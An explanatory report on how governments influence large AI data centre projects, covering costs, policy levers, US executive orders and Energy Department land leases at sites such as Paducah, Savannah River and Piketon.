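# How governments host and direct large AI computing projects: federal sites, public funding and state-led programmes

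## The means by which a government can direct AI computing

AI data centres are buildings where companies train and run artificial intelligence models. The largest now draw about a gigawatt of electricity, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Private firms own the leading sites, but governments have started to intervene in where firms build them, who pays for them and what the computers do. The United States offers federal land and licenses chip exports, the European Union plans to subsidise large computing sites, and the Chinese state plans a national computing network. Some authors want governments to take over the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. A government's influence over a project depends largely on which part of the project it supplies.

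### What an AI data centre consists of

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI data centres through satellite images and permits, defines one as one or more neighbouring buildings that share a hardware owner or facility operator and run hardware specialised for AI. OpenAI's Stargate campus at Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres. Its halls hold racks, which are cabinets a little over two metres tall. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 AI chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in a conventional data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Air cannot remove such concentrated heat, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and carries the heat to large chillers outdoors. Substations deliver electricity from the grid, on-site gas turbines or both, and diesel generators usually provide backup.

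Most of the money for a large AI site goes into computing equipment. A Columbia Business School slide deck puts the cost of a 200-megawatt training site at $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion is for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and its fittings, and $0.4 billion for substations and grid works. The chips also wear out or become outdated long before the building does. Epoch AI's cost model puts a typical one-gigawatt site at about $8.5 billion a year, or $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years. A government that pays for the building is therefore funding the cheaper, longer-lasting part, and someone else will have to buy new chips within a few years.

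The owner, operator and user of a computing site can be separate companies. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, owns the Colossus 1 site in Memphis, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic, a competitor of SpaceXAI, as the user.

Tenants train and serve AI models there. In training, many thousands of chips work on a single job, often for months, and constantly exchange results as they adjust the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished system. Developers prefer to train in one place because links between distant sites add points of failure. Serving, which engineers call inference, runs the finished weights to answer users. Each request occupies few chips, so a company can spread the work over many sites, and distance hardly matters. Epoch AI estimates that a signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, while a model needs around ten seconds to write a thousand words. Serving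 is already the larger business for some providers. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October 2026 that it brought in well over half of the AI revenue of the company's cloud arm, according to Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard*.

A government that cares about new capabilities will focus first on training, while one that cares about access for its hospitals or army will focus on serving. Training and serving look much the same from outside a site. Epoch AI acknowledges that it often does not know who is using the chips once a site is running.

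### Six questions, and the answers for a private campus

Six questions help distinguish government-backed projects from one another. The table gives the answers for the ordinary case, a campus that a technology company builds on private land for its own business.

| Question | Ordinary private campus |
|---|---|
| Who owns the land? | The company, or a developer that leases to it |
| Who pays? | The company, its lenders and outside investors, with help from state and local tax breaks |
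| Who owns the chips? | The company, or a cloud provider that rents them out |
| Who decides what runs on them? | The company and its paying tenants, within general law |
| Who guards the site? | The company's own guards and security engineers |
| Who bears the loss? | Shareholders, lenders and landlords, and in part electricity customers |

Most US states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax. *The Compute Coalition*, a study by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, values typical state incentives at $338 million over the life of a 100-megawatt site. The public therefore already helps fund private data centres but gets no say over the chips in return.

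Losses can also spread to other parties. Research Wiki's *AI Capex & Datacenters*, an unsigned compilation, reports that outside investors financed Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana through a $27.3 billion vehicle. Meta's first lease runs for only four years, but it guarantees the property's residual value for sixteen. Electricity customers bear a further share. The independent monitor of PJM, a large American grid operator, attributed $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from PJM's latest capacity auction to data centres, according to the Primer Desk, an anonymous site and so a weak source.

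A gigawatt site is hard to guard even if its owner is willing. Several thousand construction workers from many firms pass through it, and its rows of chillers are visible in satellite images.

### Why power and permits set the pace

Developers can build a data centre faster than they can get electricity to it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the time from project approval to first operation at about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany, excluding early planning and land permits. Much of that time is spent waiting for a grid connection, which takes one to three years in most of the United States and up to seven in northern Virginia, where data centres cluster. In North America, large transformers take more than two years on average to arrive.

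Many developers therefore generate power on site, usually with gas turbines, which can save a year or more. But turbines cost more to run than a grid connection and need air-quality permits, and large ones now take two to three years to deliver. SpaceXAI has installed about 2.5 gigawatts of turbines for its Colossus 2 campus, on the border of Tennessee and Mississippi, but emissions rules will eventually let it run only about 1.24 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute*. An agreement with Mississippi lets it run the rest until July 2027. Local opposition and lawsuits have delayed the start of Stratos, a Utah project planned to reach as much as nine gigawatts, according to Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*.

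Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt American site worth roughly $10 billion over its life. They estimate that a one-year delay costs $543 million, while a doubling of electricity prices costs $441 million. They used mostly public data and call their conclusions tentative, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts. That ranking explains why a government with little money may still be able to attract developers by reducing delays.

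### The scale of private building

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend a combined $720 billion to $740 billion on capital expenditure (spending on lasting assets) in 2026, according to a tally in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) made after their third-quarter results. They spent $413 billion in 2025 and $224 billion in 2024 (Quartz, 2026). These totals include non-AI spending, such as Amazon's warehouses, but most of the money goes to chips and server sites.

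The campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, is the largest in operation by electrical power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates its power for computing equipment at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, compared with 946 for Colossus 2. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so the gap is well within the margin of error. Colossus 2 leads in computing power. Microsoft's campus in Wisconsin should pass both in electrical power in 2028, at about 2,263 megawatts.

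Few governments can buy influence at these prices. The four companies are spending about $2 billion a day. Scaling up the Columbia figures fivefold gives a cost of about $41 billion for a single one-gigawatt campus, while the US Energy Department's entire annual budget is roughly $50 billion. Public money could matter more if private money ran short, and there are signs of strain. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had a combined free cash flow of minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter, compared with plus $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. However, a case study of Anthropic's expansion listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* research concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

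A government's remaining leverage comes from things companies cannot simply buy: permission, a grid connection, a large site ready for building, and time. If the cost of delay rises in proportion to size, saving the developer of a one-gigawatt campus a year is worth around $5 billion to the developer, and the government can ask for a good deal in return. Its bargaining position is strongest before it approves the project, and depends on the developer having no equally fast site in another state or country.

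### The means, from weakest to strongest

By offering faster permits, a government can influence whether, where and when a company builds, as well as pollution and grid costs. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend quick reviews for projects that commit to clean energy, grid investment or tax payments. The company still makes all decisions about chips, models and customers. The US federal government has even less influence because states, counties, utilities and regional grid operators each control part of the process, whereas Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to prioritise AI sites. Penalties may not deter companies either. In October 2026 Mississippi's environmental regulator sought about $6.1 million from a SpaceXAI subsidiary, alleging that it had begun earthworks at three sites before a storm-water permit covered them, according to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range*. On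 the Carnegie model, a single 100-megawatt site loses that much value in about three days of delay.

A government that leases out public land also gains a landlord's powers. Under a ground lease, the tenant builds and owns the buildings, while the government chooses the site and the tenant, sets the rent and can add conditions such as inspections, security standards or a reserved share of the computing capacity. It can end the lease if the tenant breaks these conditions. The tenant decides what the computers run unless the lease provides otherwise. US presidential orders in 2025 opened federal land to such leases. Bare land is a small part of a data centre's cost, so a tenant will accept demanding terms only where the site comes with electricity or a quicker environmental review.

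A government can use grants and loans to choose which projects go ahead and to attach conditions to each payment. A grant can require a location, a completion date or free computing time for universities, and a loan can restrict what the borrower does until it repays. The state also takes on the risk that a project fails, as when the solar manufacturer Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011 and left American taxpayers exposed on a federal loan of about $535 million. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that the public may get too little in return for computing that only lowers private research costs, with no public claim on the resulting intellectual property. Phillips-Robins and colleagues oppose any subsidy for an industry this profitable. They argue that a subsidy must be very large to change where a company builds, because most of the cost is computing equipment,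 which is priced much the same everywhere.

A government can also act as a customer. If it signs a long contract for a large part of a site, it becomes the anchor tenant, whose commitment lets the developer raise money. It decides what runs on its share of the site, who can access those machines and which tests a model must pass before officials use it. The company controls the rest of the site, and the government's influence ends with the contract. The Defense Production Act gives the US president a stronger power, to require firms to accept government orders and fill them ahead of others.

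Licences work by prohibiting what they do not permit, so they cannot start a project or make a company work on a problem that does not interest it. An export licence for AI chips can name the permitted users, require security measures and reporting, and cap the quantity. It can apply to sites abroad where the licensing government owns nothing. Governments could put similar duties on companies at home. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) groups these duties into four kinds: notice before a frontier training run, information on physical and cyber security, reports of large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and the results of safety tests. Cloud providers could do much of the checking. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and colleagues, which describes these providers as potential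 record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

A state needs its own facility for that. In the government-owned, contractor-operated model, the state owns the land, buildings and equipment, and a company, university or non-profit runs them under contract. The United States built much of the Manhattan Project this way. The University of California ran Los Alamos, and the chemical company DuPont built and operated the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Sixteen of the Energy Department's seventeen national laboratories still follow the model, as do several Army ammunition plants.

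The division of labour is fairly stable. The agency sets the mission, the budget and the security rules, and decides who gets time on the machines. The contractor hires the staff, manages the work and chooses most of the technical methods, while the government reimburses its costs and pays a fee that can depend on performance. If a programme fails, the public bears almost all of the loss. The arrangement exists because contractors can recruit and pay specialists more freely than a ministry can. But this also means that after some decades the contractor's staff hold much of the expertise, and the agency may struggle to judge what they tell it.

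The Genesis Mission relies on these laboratories for AI research. Their supercomputers serve many scientific users, and *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) warns against equating a national supercomputer with a private training cluster. It also describes an advantage of public computing, that a government can support independent testing without asking a company for access. To match the private campuses, a laboratory would need larger appropriations for computing than any has had.

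An equity stake can give a government influence over a whole company rather than a single site, but how much depends on the terms. In August 2025 the US government converted promised public funds into just under 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, without taking a board seat. Taxpayers share in any gain, but the company's managers still make the decisions. Two months earlier, when Nippon Steel of Japan bought US Steel, the government obtained a single "golden share" with a veto over decisions such as moving jobs abroad. That veto gives it more control than its stake in Intel does. A similar share in an AI developer could let a government block the sale of model weights or the choice of a foreign site, though managers would still direct day-to-day research.

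Under nationalisation, the state is the answer to all six questions, including the last, because the public bears every loss. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites nuclear technology, which the American government controlled from the start, as a precedent for state control of a strategic technology. But private companies developed frontier AI, so a government would have to take it from owners who have rights. The US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes, and in 1952 the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Researchers could also resign after a takeover, and the state would have to pay to replace the chips every few years.

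## Leasing US Energy Department land to data centre developers

The US Energy Department owns large tracts of land where the government once enriched uranium and made plutonium for nuclear weapons. Since 2025 it has been trying to lease parts of that land to companies that would build AI data centres there at their own expense. It has chosen developers for the Savannah River Site in South Carolina and for a closed uranium plant at Paducah, Kentucky, but neither project had a signed lease as of summer 2026. These would be ground leases, so the government could use them to impose conditions on power, security or the testing of models. President Biden tried to do that in January 2025, but President Trump dropped almost all of the conditions six months later.

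### What each president asked of developers

Six days before he left office, Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). It directed the Defense and Energy departments each to find at least three sites for a "frontier AI data center", meaning one that could develop a model roughly as good as the best of its time. Companies would compete for the sites, own what they built and accept a common set of lease terms. Trump revoked that order on 23 July 2025 with Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), which mostly concerns faster permits. It covers any project that adds more than 100 megawatts of demand for AI work, along with the power plants, grid equipment and chip factories that support such projects.

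| Subject | Order 14141 (Biden, January 2025) | Order 14318 (Trump, July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Power source | Developer procures enough new clean power to match the data centre's use hour by hour | No clean-power condition; gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment all qualify for faster permits |
| Cost | Developer pays for everything, including environmental reviews, grid works, decommissioning and a market rent | No such rule; the Commerce Department is to offer support such as loans, grants and tax incentives |
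| Security | Cyber, supply-chain and physical standards that cover model weights; limits on risky investors | No condition for Energy Department sites |
| Model evaluation | Agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to assess models for national security and other serious risks | None |
| Labour | Selection takes account of prevailing wages, apprenticeships and union agreements | None |
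| Deadlines | Target of starting construction by 1 January 2026 and running at full capacity by 31 December 2027 | Deadlines for agencies, none for developers |

The power condition was the most demanding. Many companies claim to run on clean energy because they buy as much of it over a year as they consume, even if gas plants supply them at night. Biden's version instead required clean power to come from new sources and reach the data centre in the hours when it was needed. Nuclear, geothermal, solar, wind and hydroelectric plants all counted, as did gas plants that captured at least 90 per cent of their carbon dioxide. The department's later plans for Paducah and Savannah River would not have met this condition, because both start with gas and no carbon capture has been announced for either.

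Biden's order also set several conditions, none of which are in Trump's, for companies that developed AI on federal land. The owner or operator of a data centre had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, then a testing body within the Commerce Department, for joint research and evaluations of any model that companies developed, ran or stored there. It had to disclose its investors and exclude any that the two departments considered a security risk. It also had to offer the government access to the models for national security work, on terms at least as good as the market's. Operators had to plan to rent out spare computing capacity to start-ups, and either buy a share of their most advanced chips from American factories or prepare to do so.

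It is hard to judge how much the public lost. Biden's order was in force for only six months and no developer signed a lease under it, so nobody knows whether companies would have accepted the terms or built elsewhere. Several conditions were also weaker than they look. The labour standards affected a bidder's chances but were not a lease term, and the agreement on model evaluation gave the government no power to stop a company from releasing a model. Many of the duties applied only as far as the departments judged them to be in the public interest.

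Trump's order directs the Energy Department to offer "appropriate authorizations" for its sites, so officials can still write security or testing requirements into individual leases. But they no longer have to, and a developer can now resist any condition that its competitors have avoided.

As under Biden's terms, applicants alone would fund the leases described in *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*, the Department of Energy's notice for its Idaho site. Applicants may also discuss providing computing to the government, according to Mondaq's *DOE opportunity to lease INL land for AI data centers*, but this is optional, whereas Biden had required access to models.

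### Legal authority and environmental review

Trump's order names two statutes that allow the Energy Department to lease its land. The first, 42 U.S.C. 2201, comes from the Atomic Energy Act and gives the department general powers over property. The second, 42 U.S.C. 7256, covers land that the department does not currently need at sites it is closing or reorganising. It limits a lease to ten years unless the Energy Secretary grants an option to renew for longer. It also lets the department accept payment in kind, as Biden's order did, or rent below the market rate, which Biden's order would have ruled out.

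A lease signed in 2026 for the full ten years allowed would expire four or five years after the planned completion of the Paducah campus, and few lenders would finance a campus on those terms. If the department relies on the second statute, the option to renew will be one of the most valuable things it can offer developers, and it could tie renewal to conditions on security or power.

Leasing federal land for a large project normally requires an environmental review under the National Environmental Policy Act. The most thorough review, an environmental impact statement, can take years and gives opponents material for a lawsuit. The lightest is a categorical exclusion. An agency decides in advance that a class of actions normally has no significant effect on the environment, and can then approve each one without a detailed study.

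Biden had planned to shorten the process by having the Defense Department lead a single study of the common effects of AI data centres, which shorter reviews of each site could then build on. He wanted all construction permits issued by the end of 2025 if possible. Trump relied much more on exclusions. He gave agencies ten days to list any existing exclusions that could help data centres, and told them to work with the White House's environmental council on new ones. Energy Department officials told bidders they would apply exclusions liberally to the projects selected in Idaho, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*.

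Trump's order also shortens other stages. Wildlife agencies are to hold one consultation covering the next ten years of common construction work, instead of a new one for each site. The Army is to consider a standard nationwide permit for data centre work that affects rivers and wetlands. A federal permitting council can publish a timetable for each project and track whether agencies keep to it. Federal funding of less than half of a project's cost will not normally trigger an environmental review, but this does little for a leased site, because the lease is itself a federal decision even if the government contributes no money.

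A gigawatt campus with its own gas plant, next to contaminated ground, seems unlikely to qualify as a type of action that normally has no significant effect. Soil surveys, fences and some grid works might qualify. If the department approved an entire campus this way, it would save time at first but give opponents a good case in court, and a ruling against it could halt construction after the developer had spent heavily. The order also has little effect on approvals by state governments, which issue most air permits and regulate electricity sales.

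### How the department awards a site

The department listed 16 candidate sites on 3 April 2025 and asked companies what they would need to build there. Biden's order was still in force, and the formal competition should have opened three days earlier under its timetable. On 24 July, the day after Trump signed his own order, the department picked four of the sites: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, Paducah and Savannah River. It chose them partly for their existing infrastructure, according to Nextgov's *Energy announces first 4 AI data center sites on federal lands*.

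This shortlist was not binding. A closed uranium plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, was one of the 16 sites but not one of the four shortlisted. In March 2026 it became the first site with a named developer, according to the Associated Press' *Trump officials announce 10-gigawatt data center, gas plants* (2026).

The department then issued formal requests for proposals, starting with Idaho on 8 September 2025, followed by Oak Ridge and Savannah River later that month and Paducah in November. Bidders had to take on construction, operation and eventual decommissioning, and arrange their own connection to the grid. Officials would judge them on the readiness of their technology, their finances and their plans for obtaining permits, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025). Biden's list had sixteen criteria, including the quality of the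 AI training planned for the site, the skill of the scientists involved and the effect on competition between AI companies. The newer criteria mostly cover whether a bidder can build and run a large data centre, with little about what the computers will be used for.

A developer that wins a competition must still negotiate a lease, agreeing on rent, boundaries and conditions with the department while agencies carry out environmental, safety and security reviews. Construction can start only when the developer has the land and the necessary permits. Getting from the request for proposals to the choice of a negotiating partner took ten months at Savannah River and about eight at Paducah. Biden had allowed three months, which now looks unrealistic.

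### Savannah River

The Savannah River Site covers 310 square miles and once produced plutonium and tritium for nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for the weapons stockpile, ran the site's data centre competition and offered ten tracts totalling 3,103 acres. On 20 July 2026 it chose Amentum, an engineering company that does a lot of government work, to negotiate a phased lease.

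Amentum, in a consortium that includes the data centre company DC BLOX, proposes a one-gigawatt data centre with about two gigawatts of generation on site. Gas would supply the power at first and advanced nuclear reactors later, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). The announced plan has no date for the switch to nuclear, so gas could supply the campus for much of its life.

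MeriTalk reported that the agency stressed its choice of Amentum was not a final lease award. The two sides must still negotiate the lease, and the project needs permits, safety and security reviews and other federal approvals. The security review could restore some of what Trump's order left out, because the site still handles nuclear materials and the agency has good reason to care who works nearby. But a review designed to protect the nuclear site from those people will not necessarily protect an AI company's model weights from theft.

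### Paducah

The plans for Paducah are further along. On 29 July 2026 the department announced that Brookfield, an investment firm, would develop and operate a 1.8-gigawatt data centre campus there. NextEra Energy, a large power company, would build and own two gigawatts of gas generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries. The partners would provide more than $100 billion of private money, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). Two local electricity cooperatives, Big Rivers and Jackson Purchase, would supply the power under an agreement that Kentucky's utility regulator must still approve. The department expects about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones.

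It also expects construction to finish in 2031. The companies' joint statement, quoted in Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky*, gives 2032. The later date is probably safer to use, since the companies will do the building. Either date is at least three years after Biden's target for full operation. The joint statement also puts the capacity available for computing at just over 1.2 gigawatts. The rest of the 1.8 gigawatts presumably covers cooling, electrical losses and a reserve.

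Brookfield had no customer for the campus when it announced the project. A spokesman told reporters that it was still talking to possible users, according to WTOP. The government had therefore chosen a landlord without knowing which AI company would be the tenant, and it was unclear who would own most of the chips or decide what ran on them.

The lease was unfinished too. In late August a department spokesman said leases at Paducah and Portsmouth still had to be completed and signed. Two months later, NextEra's chief executive told investors about definitive agreements for three energy hubs elsewhere, which the governments of Japan and South Korea are helping to finance. He mentioned a private hub in western Kentucky, presumably Paducah, only as a concept, according to The Vanguard USA's *Japan, Korea fund 16.5 GW NextEra gas for AI hubs*, a weak source that relays a trade publication. A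 project this large can easily change or shrink before anyone signs a lease.

### Idaho and Oak Ridge

The Energy Department offered by far the most land in Idaho, about 44,000 acres at a working nuclear research laboratory. It preferred bids that combined data centres with new energy technology, particularly small nuclear reactors. According to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025), applications were due on 7 November 2025, with later ones accepted on a rolling basis, and the department planned to choose by 19 December. Almost a year later, no choice had become public.

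The terms may help to explain this. The department would not let developers use the laboratory's electricity network or its federal water rights, and it would not supply a fibre connection, according to Hogan Lovells. A developer would have to buy water rights on the open market in a dry state, and either arrange a grid connection or generate all its own power. The Idaho site is therefore little different from private desert land, except that the tenant would also have the federal government as its landlord. Small reactors would add further delay, because developers have little experience of building them commercially.

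The department received bids for its land at Oak Ridge but turned them down. It had offered 95 acres near the national laboratory and 150 acres at the former K-25 uranium plant, 83 of them within a national historical park. In August 2026, a spokesman said the department was rejecting the proposals for now to concentrate on the Ohio and Kentucky leases (Pounds, *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*). He gave no other reason, and said the department had not ruled out large data centres there later. The two surrounding counties have introduced two-year moratoriums on data centres, but these do not apply within the city of Oak Ridge.

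At Oak Ridge, the department has also transferred more than 2,500 acres to the community for redevelopment, and companies that have moved in, many of them nuclear firms, have announced about $10 billion of investment, according to the Department of Energy's *Reuse of Wartime Lands in Volunteer State* (2026). A transfer is simpler than a lease for everyone involved, but the department loses the continuing control it would have as a landlord, so this would be a poor model for a government that wanted a say over AI.

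Both states are also seeking to host nuclear campuses, which may include data centres, under a separate federal programme. On 2 December 2026 the department was moving ahead with Tennessee, Utah and Oklahoma as possible hosts, while Idaho officials were still trying to get their state included (Erblat and Merzbach, 2026, *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus*). Selection would not revive the earlier data centre competition in either state.

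### How much bargaining power the land provides

The Paducah figures show that little of a data centre's cost has to do with its site. Brookfield estimates that building the data centre and its power supply will account for about 30 per cent of the $100 billion, and servers, networking equipment and chips for the other 70 per cent. Spread over 1.8 gigawatts, the total is about $56 billion per gigawatt ($17 billion for construction and $39 billion for equipment), or roughly $80 billion per gigawatt of computing capacity.

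Paducah's cost per gigawatt is well above the $41 billion implied by the Columbia Business School figures. Its total includes a power plant and batteries, but they explain only a small part of the gap. Per gigawatt, construction accounts for about $4 billion of the difference and equipment for about $11 billion. Brookfield may be assuming more expensive chips, since the campus will not be complete for about another five years. It has not published a breakdown, and the equipment figure can only be a rough guess because no customer has signed up.

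The land is worth very little by comparison. The whole Paducah site covers about 3,550 acres. Even at $100,000 an acre, far more than farmland in western Kentucky costs, it would be worth $355 million, about a third of one per cent of the project.

Scaled up to 1.8 gigawatts, the Carnegie estimate for the cost of delay implies that saving a year at Paducah would be worth nearly $10 billion to the developers, more than 25 times the generous estimate for the land. So the department's bargaining power depends on whether its site gets a data centre running sooner than a private site would.

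Development at Paducah might be faster because the former uranium enrichment plant, which used enormous amounts of electricity, left behind transmission lines, water infrastructure and roads. The companies say that these will significantly speed up the start of work. But NextEra still has to build a large gas plant and upgrade the transmission lines, and the state regulator has yet to approve the power agreement. The published dates are for completion of the whole campus. The first phase may open well before then, but the companies have not published a date for it, so their claim about speed is difficult to test.

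The department's bargaining power will also shrink once it signs. Until then, it can choose another bidder or choose none, as it did at Oak Ridge. Afterwards, it could threaten to end the lease, but the developer knows that a government would be very reluctant to evict a $100 billion campus over a missed security inspection. Smaller penalties, such as fines or a suspension of further construction, are much more credible, but they need to be in the lease from the beginning.

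Another problem is that the department is negotiating with Brookfield, a property developer, but the company that rents the computing space will make the decisions about AI models. Even Biden's evaluation clause applied to the data centre owners and operators that had contracts with the government. At Paducah it would have bound Brookfield, which has no models to test, but not necessarily the AI company renting the space. If the government wants a say over the models, it needs to require Brookfield to include the same conditions in its contracts with customers. The best time to do that is before Brookfield finds a customer, because afterwards the government will have to persuade two companies.

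The AI company will be able to move to another site each time it replaces its chips. Brookfield and NextEra will own buildings and turbines that they cannot move, so they are likely to oppose any lease condition that might drive their customer away.

### Local objections

The Paducah site is contaminated. The department expects the clean-up to cost about $17 billion and to finish in 2065, more than 30 years after the data centre is built, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). Workers still have to demolish buildings, take apart uranium equipment and treat a large plume of polluted groundwater. Byron Gary, an attorney at the Kentucky Resources Council, an environmental group, has warned that developers must take great care if they build on the site or pump water from beneath it. A residents' group, Protect McCracken County, objects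 that the data centre and a planned uranium enrichment project are going ahead without an independent study of their effects. It says both projects are beside a river that supplies drinking water to five million people downstream.

Supporters reply that the project puts damaged land back to use while the clean-up continues. It does, but the July announcement does not commit the developers to paying for any of the clean-up, and rent is unlikely to cover much of it. If the whole $17 billion has yet to be spent, the clean-up will cost about $440 million a year, more than the generous estimate for the entire value of the land. The project may help more by bringing in a large employer next door, which would have a strong reason to press Congress to keep funding the work.

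The developers have a better answer on water use. They plan a closed-loop system that recirculates its cooling water, while the old uranium plant could draw up to 30 million gallons a day from the Ohio River, according to UA.News' *US announces $100 billion AI energy hub in Kentucky*, which relays another outlet's report. But the cooling system doesn't address the concern about disturbing contaminated ground. The independent study that residents want would do more to address it, but a categorical exclusion would let the department skip that study. Gary has asked the department not to bypass the usual permits. Given how vague the public plans still are, a full environmental review seems a reasonable request, even though it would reduce the time savings that make the site attractive.

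Gary also objects to the climate effect of the gas plant, which would be the largest in Kentucky. The department's main reply is about the supply and price of electricity, not emissions. Batteries will not reduce the plant's emissions much unless they store power from a cleaner source.

His other worry is that ordinary customers will subsidise the power plant and the transmission upgrades. The official answer is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. The Associated Press reported that, at a White House meeting in March 2026, Trump urged technology firms to build power plants for their new data centres so that households would not pay for the industry's growth through their electricity bills. At Paducah, the companies have promised to pay for all of the dedicated power supply, and the department says surplus electricity will go to the regional grid and help lower bills.

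The surplus may be small. The companies advertise 4.6 gigawatts of "dedicated generation resources", but 2.6 gigawatts of that is batteries, which store electricity rather than generate it. The gas plant's two gigawatts exceed the campus's maximum demand by only 0.2 gigawatts. When part of the plant shuts down for repairs, the campus will need its batteries or the grid. Grid batteries typically run for about four hours at full power. If these do too, they could power the whole campus for just under six hours. The region would still gain if the campus usually ran well below its maximum, or if the batteries helped at times of high demand.

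A larger risk for local customers is that the campus closes early or never fills up. Big Rivers is a cooperative, so its losses fall on its members. When two aluminium smelters that used most of its power ended their contracts in 2013 and 2014, it raised rates for its remaining customers. This time NextEra owns the gas plant, which offers some protection, but how much depends on what the cooperatives have agreed to buy and for how long, and the pledge does not settle this. Kentucky's regulator could reduce the risk by making its approval depend on minimum payments from the campus and a financial guarantee in case it closes. The Energy Department could require the same guarantee in its lease.

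## The OpenAI and SoftBank campus at Piketon, Ohio

The largest AI campus that the US Energy Department has announced is at Piketon, in southern Ohio, around another closed uranium plant. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, plans to build 17 data centres there and rent them all to OpenAI for 20 years. In March 2026 officials described it as a project on federal land. SB Energy has since told regulators it will put most of the buildings on private land nearby, so the government may have more influence over the campus through its power supply than as its landlord.

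### From uranium enrichment to an OpenAI lease

The Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant enriched uranium from 1954 to 2001, and the Energy Department is still demolishing it and cleaning up the contamination. On 20 March 2026 the Energy, Commerce and Interior secretaries announced a ten-gigawatt data centre in Piketon. SoftBank would build up to ten gigawatts of generation alongside it, including 9.2 from gas, and Japan would provide $33.3 billion for the gas plants under a trade agreement, as AP reported. SoftBank and the utility AEP Ohio would also carry out $4.2 billion of transmission work.

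OpenAI announced its lease five months later, on 17 August. It expects the first 800 megawatts of computing capacity in 2028 and construction to continue until 2032, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). Nvidia announced on the same day that it would support SB Energy's credit and be the site's only supplier of AI chips.

OpenAI has leased the whole campus, although some reports describe it as renting most of it because it leases eight gigawatts out of ten. The ten gigawatts refers to generation, which supports eight gigawatts of computing (NVIDIA, 2026), a gap like the one at Paducah. The 17 buildings have a combined computing capacity of 8,024 megawatts, or 472 each. *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026), a local reporter's review of permit records and SB Energy's stock-market filing, reports that SB Energy has a separate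 lease with an OpenAI affiliate for each building. Separate leases should make it easier to stop the project partway.

SB Energy has had trouble raising money since then. It planned to go public in September, but its bankers struggled to find enough buyers at the $50 billion or higher valuation it wanted, according to Farrell's *Wall Street skeptical of data centre boom amid AI investment concerns*. By October it was considering waiting until December or the following year, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*. Federal officials continued to promote the project, and Assistant Energy Secretary Tim Walsh visited Cincinnati that month to do so, according to Steffen's *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio* (2026). On 18 November the commissioners of Pike County, where the site lies, approved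 a non-binding term sheet on taxes and payments.

### Who can refuse what

The campus depends on many separate agreements and permits, several of them unsigned.

| Party | Part in the project | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | Owns the former uranium plant | A lease of federal land |
| SB Energy | Builds, owns and runs the data centres | To start buildings that it cannot finance |
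| OpenAI | Rents all 17 buildings and decides what runs in them | To pay for a campus it no longer wants, at a cost that depends on unpublished lease terms |
| Nvidia | Supplies the chips, invests in SB Energy and guarantees part of the site's value | To extend its guarantee to the last eight buildings |
| Commerce Department and Japan | Select and fund the gas plants | The department can favour other projects; Japan can decline to pay, but risks higher tariffs |
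| AEP Ohio | Builds transmission lines | Little outright, but the campus cannot grow faster than the grid works |
| Pike County | Grants tax exemptions | To sign a binding agreement |
| Army Corps of Engineers and Ohio's environmental agency | Issue permits to fill streams and wetlands | The permits, or a site layout that does too much damage |
| Ohio Power Siting Board | Approves power plants | The gas plants, though not the data centres |

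Japan's position follows from a memorandum it signed with the United States in September 2025. Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs, and the American president chooses the projects. The Piketon gas plants would take up about 6 per cent of the total.

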